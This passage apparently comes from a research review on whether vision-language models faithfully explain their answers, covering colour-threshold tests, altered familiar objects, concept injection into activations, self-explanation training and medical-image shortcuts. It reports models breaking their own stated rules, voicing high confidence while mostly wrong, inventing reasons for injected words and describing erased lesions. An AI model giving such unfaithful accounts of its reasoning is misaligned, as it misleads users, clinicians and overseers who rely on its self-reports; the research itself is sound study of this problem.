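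Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of the model's 34 layers. A cue that acts through purely visual features might be harder for the model to describe, which could partly explain why it fails to mention thick outlines and other marks. Nobody has tested this directly.

The method takes a lot of computation and still depends on human judgment. Producing a graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one high-end processor, and working out what its roughly 1,000 features represent takes about 20 hours of processor time. The experts label features in the image partly by using attention maps, which sometimes miss the relevant region. The researchers also ran the interventions on the version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original, and judged the effects by inspection instead of measuring success rates.

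## Stated colour rules compared with actual colour judgments

A heat map can't show whether a model called an apple red because enough of it was red or because apples usually are. A model can state the first reason as a rule, such as that an object counts as red once half of it is red. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs and people for such rules, then compared the rules with the colours both groups named in partly coloured drawings. An experimenter can test a stated threshold against the model's answers, just as they can test a prediction about a missing input.

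### Drawings from white to fully coloured

The researchers took black-and-white outline drawings and filled in a set share of each object with one colour, in 13 steps from 0% to 100%. Each step kept the coloured patches of the previous one and added more. The resulting dataset, Graded Color Attribution, has about 20,000 pictures of three kinds:

- objects in their usual colour, such as a red apple
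- objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry
- plain shapes, such as a yellow pentagon, which have no usual colour

If a model treats a 20% red apple differently from a 20% yellow pentagon, its knowledge of apples may be the reason.

For each picture, the model names the object's colour and states the smallest share of pixels that must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. If X is the stated threshold and Y the share actually coloured, a faithful response is

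- the added colour, if Y ≥ X
- white, if Y < X

Suppose a model states a threshold of 50% and is shown an apple that is 20% red. The apple is below the threshold, so the model's rule requires "white", and answering "red" breaks the rule. If the model had stated a threshold of 15%, "red" would have been faithful.

There is no correct threshold for how much red makes an apple red, so a model fails only when its judgments depart from the rule it stated. This separates faithfulness from accuracy except at the extremes, since an apple with no red in it is not red under any sensible rule.

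### How often the models broke their rules

GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects in their usual colour. This figure seems to be for the amounts of colour at which it did worst, not an average over all drawings, because models nearly always followed their rules when a drawing was almost white or fully coloured. They did worst when 20% to 50% of the object was coloured. At worst, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed its rule about 40% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B little more than 20%.

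Nemitz and colleagues also report a calibration error, which covers the whole range. A model that always followed its rule would name the colour 0% of the time below its threshold and 100% of the time above it. The calibration error is the average gap between this ideal and what the model did, so lower is better. The last column estimates how far the stated threshold rose between white and fully coloured drawings of objects in their usual colour:

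| Model | Error, usual colour | Error, unusual colour | Error, plain shapes | Rise in stated threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 28 |

Every model did best on plain shapes. For objects in their usual colour, the models tended to name the colour when too little of the drawing was coloured, and all five did so for most drawings that were only 20% coloured. All except Claude Opus 4.6 also named a colour for 15–25% of the objects that had none, though they never did this for shapes.

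The drawings of objects contain more black and grey lines than the shapes, which might have affected the answers. Among pictures with similar amounts of effective colour, models still followed their rules less often on objects in their usual colour. The difference was 5.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.6 to 32.4 points for the others.

The researchers conclude that knowledge of an object's usual colour competes with the picture and the stated rule. This explains the apples better than the blue strawberries, since knowing that strawberries are red is no reason to call a mostly white one blue. Models might instead rule out white because strawberries are not usually white, which leaves blue as the only colour to name. Objects that are usually white, such as eggs, would test this idea. If it is right, models should keep calling a partly coloured egg white even when their stated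 rule would count it as coloured.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the answers depended on what the drawing showed as well as on the amount of colour. The stated rules omitted the drawing's content, since a rule of 50% implies that only the amount of colour matters.

### Rules that change with the picture

The models' thresholds rose as the drawings became more colourful. For objects in their usual colour, Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30% on white drawings to over 60% on fully coloured ones. The rise disappeared when models stated the rule before being shown the drawing. Nemitz and colleagues infer that the models construct a rule each time instead of retrieving a stable one.

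A model with a more stable rule does not necessarily follow it more often. GPT-5-mini's threshold hardly moved, but its answers often broke its rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had a less stable threshold but followed its rule most faithfully. In four of the five models, the threshold also rose more for plain shapes than for objects in their usual colour, although the models followed their rules better on shapes.

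The researchers asked for the rule in four different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these responses to an apple that was 10% red:

| When the model stated its rule | Threshold (%) | Colour named | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the picture, in the same reply as the colour | 30 | Red | No |
| With the picture, before the colour question | 30 | Red | No |
| Before seeing the picture | 65 | White | Yes |
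| After naming the colour | 75 | White | Yes |

In the second case, the model estimated that 15–25% of the apple was red and described it as "predominantly white", then called it red. Its answer contradicted its own estimate, so misreading the picture can't explain why it broke the rule.

The two faithful responses are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. When the model stated its rule last, it had already answered, and any threshold above 10% would have matched that answer. When it stated the rule first, it estimated the red area at 30–40%, compared this with its 65% threshold and answered "white". It may have treated the rule as an instruction. A model can make a self-report true by following it, without being able to predict how it would have answered had it not stated the rule first.

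### Whether people follow their rules

For comparison, 173 people each judged 90 drawings and chose a threshold on a slider, either before or after the drawings. Both groups named the colour at about half the coverage they said they required:

| When people stated their rule | Average stated threshold (%) | Actual threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60 | 33 |
| After the drawings | 52 | 26 |

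People also often broke their rules, by the definition applied to the models. When half the object was coloured, only about 30% of their answers were faithful, lower than GPT-5-mini's worst result. Nemitz and colleagues still conclude that people follow their rules but overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. Someone who thinks a drawing is 60% coloured when it is 33% coloured would be applying a 60% rule correctly.

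This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The cited research found overestimates of 10–20%. Even if that means 20 percentage points, a person with a 60% rule should switch at 40%, not 33%. The researchers asked the models to estimate coverage, but they don't report asking the participants to do the same.

The paper also reports that people were over 80% faithful to their actual thresholds. But these thresholds come from the same colour judgments, so anyone who switches at a steady point will score well, whatever rule they stated. A model that states a threshold of 50% but always switches at 15% would also look faithful by this measure.

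There is better evidence that the stated rule influenced people. Those who stated their rule first required more colour before naming the colour than those who stated it last, so committing to a threshold seems to have made them stricter. A more direct test would be whether individuals with higher stated thresholds also required more colour. Stated thresholds varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 20 points in each group, and some people could have ignored their own rule without this showing in the averages.

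Overestimating colour coverage may also explain some of the rule violations by GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. When asked what percentage of an object's pixels had the colour, these three models tended to overestimate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini gave estimates close to the truth. Overestimation is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5-mini's violations, unless the model estimated coverage differently when naming colours. That is possible, since even Claude Opus 4.6's estimates for the same 10% red apple ranged from 10–15% to 30–40%, depending on the prompt.

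People and models differed most clearly across the three kinds of drawing. People were about equally faithful to their stated rules on objects and shapes. This fits a general tendency to overestimate coverage, which should affect apples and pentagons alike. The models were much less faithful on objects than on shapes, so overestimation alone doesn't explain their violations.

However, a difference in procedure may have contributed. People chose between three buttons, one of which was "white", while the question put to the models listed no options. A model might treat the white part of an apple as unfinished colouring and name the only colour present, and might be less likely to do so with a pentagon. Giving the models the same three options would show whether the difference matters.

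### Knowledge that replaces what is in the picture

Pictures of altered familiar things provide further evidence that knowledge of an object can displace what the picture shows. Unlike the colour test, questions about these pictures have right answers. Vo and colleagues found that models averaged 17% accuracy on pictures such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Even that figure overstates their performance, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models did no better than guessing. Without those questions, the average is about 11%. Accuracy was 17.57% for shoe logos and 0.44% for car logos, which are often small in the picture and harder to see.

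Recognising the object seems to trigger the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing a name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts the models had to count raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

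A VLM's internal states can contain the correct count even when its answer is wrong. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of a small VLM to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The probes were 95.26% accurate on the visual encoder's output and 89.08% accurate at the last layer of the language model. The VLM itself was 49.71% accurate and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

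Poor counting may explain some of the VLM's errors on animals, which Vo and colleagues attribute to the language model's knowledge overriding the visual evidence. The VLM scored only 65.52% on plain rectangles, which have no familiar number to recall, while a probe on the encoder's output scored 99.42%. The VLM's language model has only half a billion parameters, so larger models may fail for different reasons.

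The models' stated confidence was also much higher than their accuracy. When Vo and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in their counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence averaged 97.77% and o4-mini's 84.73%, but their accuracy was 16.23% and 19.54%, respectively.

Newer models vary widely. GPT-5 reached 30.72% in the original study. The results published with ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a family of models from the Chinese technology company, include scores on the same benchmark and on CountBench, which tests ordinary counting:

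| Model | Altered familiar things (%) | Ordinary counting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 |

All four models count well in ordinary pictures, so their low scores on altered ones can't be due to a general inability to count. Seed2.0 Pro's result shows that a VLM can largely avoid these errors.

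More recent models still make these mistakes. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below two much smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Reasoning was off in these tests, and switching it on in four of the open models, including Gemma 4 31B, raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points. None of these counting tests asked the models for a rule, so it is unknown whether a model that counts altered objects well would also follow its own stated colour threshold.

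## Concepts planted in a model's activations

When a model calls a mostly white apple red, an experimenter has to infer from its other answers that knowledge about apples played a part. In concept injection, the experimenter already knows the cause, having added the internal pattern for a concept, such as "dog", to the model's activations. The experimenter then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what it is. The visible input is the same with or without the injection, so the model can't work out the right answer from the picture the way it can when it says that a waterbird has webbed feet.

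### How an injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed the test on Anthropic's Claude models, using only text. To get a vector for a concept c, Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about c", recorded the activations a at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations ā for the same request about other words:

v = a − ā

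The experimenter then gives the model a different prompt and adds the vector to the internal state h of each token from the question onwards:

h′ = h + α · v

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement on order, a model could write about dogs, for example, and then infer from its own text that the concept had been injected.

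Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

### Six VLMs and one success

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to VLMs, which must also distinguish an injected concept from what is in the picture. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the human version of this ability, which is telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined.

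The model saw either a plain grey image or a picture of an object. It then filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether the experimenter had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B, so the researchers scaled each injection to the token's own state:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v̂

‖h‖ is the length of the state, and v̂ is the concept vector scaled to length 1. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the state. The researchers added it only to the tokens that open the reply and the tokens the model writes, so the tokens for the picture and the question were unchanged.

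A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection, named the concept and did not also list it as visible. With the grey image, Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 34.7% of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials (0.3%) that had none.

An injection can also make a model say a word without the model detecting anything, an effect called steering. To measure this, the researchers kept the injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma-3-27B then gave the concept 3.3% of the time. This figure counts only exact matches, and on that basis the success rate in the main test was 31.3%. The table uses exact matches for naming and shows results with the grey image:

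| Model | Reported an injection (%) | Named the concept (%) | Named it under steering alone (%) | Listed it as visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | not measurable | 48.7 |

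Only Gemma-3-27B named concepts more often when asked about thoughts than under steering alone. Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than any other model but could rarely identify them. InternVL3.5-8B also reported an injection in 150 of the 151 trials that had none.

### The right concept with the wrong source

Even Gemma-3-27B often described an injected concept as something in the picture. With the grey image, this became more common as the injection got stronger, rising from 0% of trials at a strength of 0.1 to 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. Lindsey had seen something similar in Claude, which responded to a strong injection of "dust" by describing a faint speck of it.

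An unrelated object in the picture nearly eliminated Gemma-3-27B's correct reports of the injected concept. The model usually named the object correctly, but its success rate with the concept fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and from 41.7% to 1.9% with real photographs. When the researchers injected the concept four layers earlier, the success rate was only 8% to 9%, with or without an object. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with an object than without one.

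The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the picture. The standard prompt includes a sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the success rate fell to 10.0%, and the model listed the injected concept as visible in 65% of trials. Asking about the injection before asking about the picture reduced the success rate to zero. With another wording, the model reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. These "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

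The concept was sometimes available to the model even when the model did not report it. With the prompt that asked about the injection first, pushing the model's state towards "yes" at a later layer raised the success rate from zero to 38.7%. A push towards "yes" cannot supply the right word, so the model must have had the concept without reporting it. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the same push produced more "yes" answers but hardly any correct names, and the model still listed the concept as visible. Silent failures with marks and outlines might have similarly varied causes, but nobody has tried this intervention on them.

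The researchers also injected concepts into the image tokens, using vectors computed from pictures. At layer 21, Gemma-3-27B then listed the concept as visible in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. Whether this is an error about the source is debatable, because the language model receives the picture only through these tokens and has nothing else to check them against. Injections into the answer tokens are better evidence of confusion about the source, because they leave the image tokens unchanged.

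VLMs can usually tell two real inputs apart. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 open models a picture with a caption about something else and asked what was in one or the other. The best models, including Gemma-3-12B, were nearly perfect. When the researchers swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, three of the best models still relied mostly on the kind of content, not the markers. Models may therefore identify an image partly by what its tokens are like, which would help explain why they mistake a planted visual pattern for part of the picture.

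Injected concepts also appeared in ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts, and injected the concept of an object that was not in the photograph. No caption mentioned the object without the injection, but 87% did when the researchers injected the concept into the image tokens. When they injected it into the answer tokens, 5% of captions mentioned the object at a strength of 0.2 and 42% did at 0.4. When asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model answered yes in only 12% to 19% of cases with an injection, compared with 7% without one. Injecting unrelated or random vectors had similar effects. A direct question might therefore expose some false descriptions in captions.

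These results matter for explanations because a model can name the right content and still be wrong about where it came from. Suppose a model says it can see a bird's webbed feet when the feet are under water. The idea of webbed feet may well have been active and may have affected the answer, but it came from an association with waterbirds, not from the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether hallucinations in normal use arise this way.

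One of their smaller tests bears on post hoc explanations. Lindsey had put a word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but if Lindsey had injected "bread" into its activations beforehand, Claude more often called the word intentional and made up a reason for saying it. Gemma-3-27B did not respond to injections this way. It accepted the correct name of a pictured object as its own answer in 97% of trials and rejected a wrong name in 99%. Injecting the wrong name made it accept that name in at most 1.3% of trials. It seems to have compared the word with the picture, which is a good way to spot a wrong answer but can't reveal what caused it.

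### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Correctly reporting an injection may require less self-knowledge than it appears to. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two large open text models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". If the model had partly registered the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

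In their view, the correct names come from steering, which continues while the model writes its answer. The same could be true of Gemma-3-27B, since its injections also continued throughout the reply. Its 3.3% result under steering alone is evidence against this, but steering may influence the answer to a question about an injected thought more than the answer to a request for the first word that comes to mind.

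Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. Every injection in Lindsey's test also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only the unusual state will score just as well. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections, and still could not tell manipulated prompts from injections when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer. Gemma-3-27B, the one VLM that named injected concepts reliably, largely passed this text-only test with two answers but failed it with three.

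Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent facts about its own states, and that a model can produce accurate reports without doing so. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a state vector passed some threshold. They do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for a weaker standard, under which detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on that change. They asked three text models to say which of ten positions in a text contained an injection, or to answer "none". The models were right in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They scored below chance when the injections were random vectors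 of the same length, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result. The researchers also found small groups of attention heads that affected whether a model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer that helped select which position.

But finding an injection can be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the model's internal state. Early in the model's training, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). After full training, the model's answers were 89.6% accurate. Even when the network's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The information is easy to extract from the internal state, so a model can learn to report it without having wider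 access to its own computation.

For explanations of images, the dispute over the word "introspection" matters less than the kind of influence a model would have to report. An injection disturbs the model's processing, whereas a lake behind a waterbird is normal input. If the lake changes the answer, it does so through the same processing that recognises the bird, so a mechanism that detects unusual states would not detect its influence. A model could also correctly report that a concept such as water was active without being able to report whether its answer, "waterbird", depended on that concept.

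Injection could test more directly whether a VLM can report what drove its answer. An experimenter could inject the concept "water" while a VLM classifies a bird on a plain background, keep the cases where the answer changes, and ask the model for its reasons. The experimenter would then know what had changed the answer, which is rarely possible with a natural background. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked models to name injected concepts, but not to explain answers that the concepts had changed.

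### Training models to explain themselves

Models might report what influenced their outputs more accurately if developers trained them to. Almost all experiments so far have used text. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes simpler training examples, in which the correct explanation is a single word that influenced how the model classified a text.

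Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that let a reader predict what the model would do without a cue. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the question and the chain of thought written with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
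3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence.
4. Training makes the accurate chains of thought more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

A model could pass the second step by reporting every time that the cue influenced it. The researchers therefore scored the results with the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity × specificity, which, like the monitorability score, also penalises false reports of an influence. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. In one of them, sensitivity rose from 12% to 87%, with false reports below 3%. Instructions alone helped much less. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt still scored 25 points lower than training.

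The trained models may still follow the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it was not. The trained model reasoned that it was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered "no". VLMs also acknowledged and followed misleading marks, but here the training aimed to produce that behavior.

The gains were also narrow. They extended to persuasive cues the model had not seen in training, but hardly to cues that argued against an option, where the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Training on cues did not help the reader predict answers to questions altered in other ways, such as to ask about a different substance. Separate training on such questions improved predictions by only about two points.

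Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained text models to answer the question about influence directly: if the cue were removed, how would the answer change? They took the correct replies from the model's behaviour before training. This creates a difficulty, because training can change the behaviour and make those replies out of date. The researchers therefore minimised a sum of two terms, averaged over the training examples:

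L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term rewards the correct reply e to the question q about the cue. The second penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers y to inputs x, measured by how far their probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities p₀. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Behaviour still changed somewhat, but the explanations changed with it. When the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. None of its training examples described this new behaviour. Without the second term, its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

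The explanations also extended to behaviour that the model learned separately. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers. It still predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions with 90.5% accuracy. Internal changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). This suggests that answers and explanations share part of their computation, though each model was trained and tested on a single kind of cue.

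According to Rubin and colleagues, Zilu Tang and colleagues found that a model trained to report one signal may do so accurately while relying on another that merely accompanies it. Training on interventions, which separate the two signals, reduced this reliance.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a VLM to report which image feature drove its answer. Ding and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning on edited driving pictures, but their training involved no explanations. Reinforcement learning for correct answers did not by itself make VLM-R1 report that it had followed planted cues.

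Guo and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to VLMs because SCAM's photographs come in pairs, with the writing visible in one and covered in the other. A developer could record how a VLM's answer changes between the two and train the model to predict the change. A harder test would be whether a model trained on written notes also learned to report the influence of thick outlines and backgrounds. The text-only results don't settle this. Hase and Potts's training generalized well to new persuasive cues but hardly to cues that argued against an option, and all of those cues were in words.

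## Medical images

A medical model that relies on a shortcut can look accurate until a different hospital uses it. Suppose a hospital with many pneumonia patients puts a distinctive letter in the corner of its X-rays to mark the patient's left or right side. A model trained on those X-rays can learn to predict pneumonia from the letter. At a hospital with different markers, it may miss patients who have pneumonia and diagnose it in some who don't.

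Earlier X-ray classifiers had this kind of problem. In 2018, Zech and colleagues used heat maps to show that such models tended to focus on hospital-specific features, including side markers, as described in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026). DeGrave and colleagues investigated shortcuts in 2021 with computer-generated variations of the images. Unlike those classifiers, a VLM gives reasons in words, so a doctor might hope that it would mention a side marker that influenced its answer.

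An experiment by Johannes Moll and colleagues (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. As *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) summarizes it, Moll's team added a cue to questions about chest X-rays, such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a box drawn on the image, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, as in the experiments on everyday pictures. A side marker is also an image cue, and it is much less conspicuous than a box.

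Janizek and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts in the model's activations instead of its explanations. Their method uses a second model to score how strongly each image shows each of about 20,000 concepts. It then finds a vector for each concept in the first model's activations and uses gradients to estimate how much the concept affects the probability of an answer such as "malignant". In a test on 60 models that the researchers had trained to rely on known features, the method got the direction of a misleading feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between concepts and answers. The method failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, and it needs access to the model's internals, which most hospitals would not have for a commercial model.

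### Right diagnoses with wrong findings

A doctor can at least compare a model's explanation with the image. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), physicians did this for GPT-4V's answers to 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason about which option to choose. It got 81.6% of the questions right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up.

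Of the model's 169 right answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was wrong or incomplete in 46 (27.2%), recalled knowledge was flawed in 8.9%, and reasoning was flawed in 12.4%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease. Only one physician rated each explanation in the main analysis. When a second physician rated the 34 internal medicine cases, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

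A wrong description next to a right diagnosis suggests that something else led to the diagnosis, which could be another part of the image, the patient's history or the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the last possibility on 175 questions from the same journal that clinicians considered impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%. Its accuracy without the image fell as the researchers replaced more of the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so the original options had helped it guess. With all four wrong options replaced, its accuracy was 20.0%.

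Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image. They report these as patterns and don't give rates in the main text. In another test, they replaced the image in 40 questions with one that fitted a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

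In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) measured how often a model's explanation cites an image that may not have affected its answer. They asked three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B 400 medical questions, first with the right image and then with a random one from the same benchmark. Between 68% and 74% of responses described something in the image that the question had not mentioned. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model did this and also gave the same answer for the random image. So more than half of the responses with such a description had an answer that stayed the same when the image was swapped.

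This overstates how often the description was irrelevant, because the random image sometimes supports the same answer. The comparison between versions is more informative, because all three had the same questions and images. Reinforcement learning on medical images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

*CheXthought* (2026) collected 103,592 written chains of reasoning from 501 radiologists, and records of where they directed their attention on the X-rays. The radiologists' reasoning was more factually accurate than that of leading VLMs and better matched the relevant locations on the images. Models trained on these data described images more accurately, but their descriptions may not have reflected any better which image features drove their outputs.

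### Erasing the lesion

Swapping the whole image can't show whether an answer depended on one finding, because everything else in the image changes too. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the finding. They took 219 images in which experts had outlined lesions, including colon polyps and brain tumours, and used an image-editing model to replace each lesion with plausible tissue. They then asked the same question, such as whether there was a polyp, about both versions.

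A model might answer "absent" because it notices signs of editing. The researchers therefore made a control version of each image, in which they filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share "absent" with the lesion erased − share "absent" with the control edit

where a response that refers the case also counts as "absent". As an invented example, a model that answers "absent" for 60% of the erased lesions and 15% of the control edits has a gap of 0.45. A model that always says "present" scores 0, and so does one that says "absent" whenever it detects an edit.

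Nine commercial VLMs recognised 82.9% to 88.8% of the original lesions. After the lesions were removed, the models still reported them in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images, and their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. None reported a finding on a blank image, so a hospital that tested the models only on blank images would have missed these false reports.

Some erased images may have kept traces of disease around the lesion. Specialists checked 36 of them and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. But the nine models still reported the finding on those 20 images 43.3% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so leftover traces are unlikely to be the main explanation. The models answered yes-no questions without giving reasons. If one had gone on to describe the polyp's shape and colour, it would have been describing healthy-looking tissue.

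Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported 9.6% of the erased lesions and still recognised 84.9% of the real ones. On images from new sources, it reported 8.3% of the erased lesions, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported 31.5% to 42.3%. However, it recognised only 47.6% of the real lesions there, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The model was also tested on 103 pairs of unedited frames. Each pair came from one patient's colonoscopy, and only one of the two frames contained a polyp. MedScope-4B did no better on these pairs than the model it was built from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from another hospital, but it reported more of the erased lesions (22.0% on the new sources).

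### Changing one detail in the reasoning

Even an accurate description of a lesion may have had no effect on the diagnosis. Bhowal and Mahanta tested this by editing the description. They used two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and questions from VQA-RAD. The method has four steps:

1. The model looks at the image, writes its reasoning and answers.
2. A language model changes exactly one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and states which answer the new version implies.
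3. The researchers give the edited reasoning back to the model with the original image and question.
4. They count how often the model gives the implied answer, using only cases where this differs from its answer with the unedited reasoning.

If the answer follows the edit, the model may have used the reasoning, or it may have deferred to a text that someone supplied. To separate these, the researchers varied how the model received the same edited words. In one version, they inserted the words as the model's own output, directly before the answer. In the others, they put them in the prompt under different labels. The table shows how often the two models gave the implied answer:

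| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med (%) | MedGemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As its own output, just before the answer | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to use nothing else | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| As "evidence", without the instruction | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0 | 45.9 |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0 | 42.5 |

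Removing the instruction to follow the evidence made almost no difference for LLaVA-Med and a difference of about 9 points for MedGemma. MedGemma also followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student. Deference therefore explains a modest part of MedGemma's behaviour and little of LLaVA-Med's. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the edited detail rather than to new wording.

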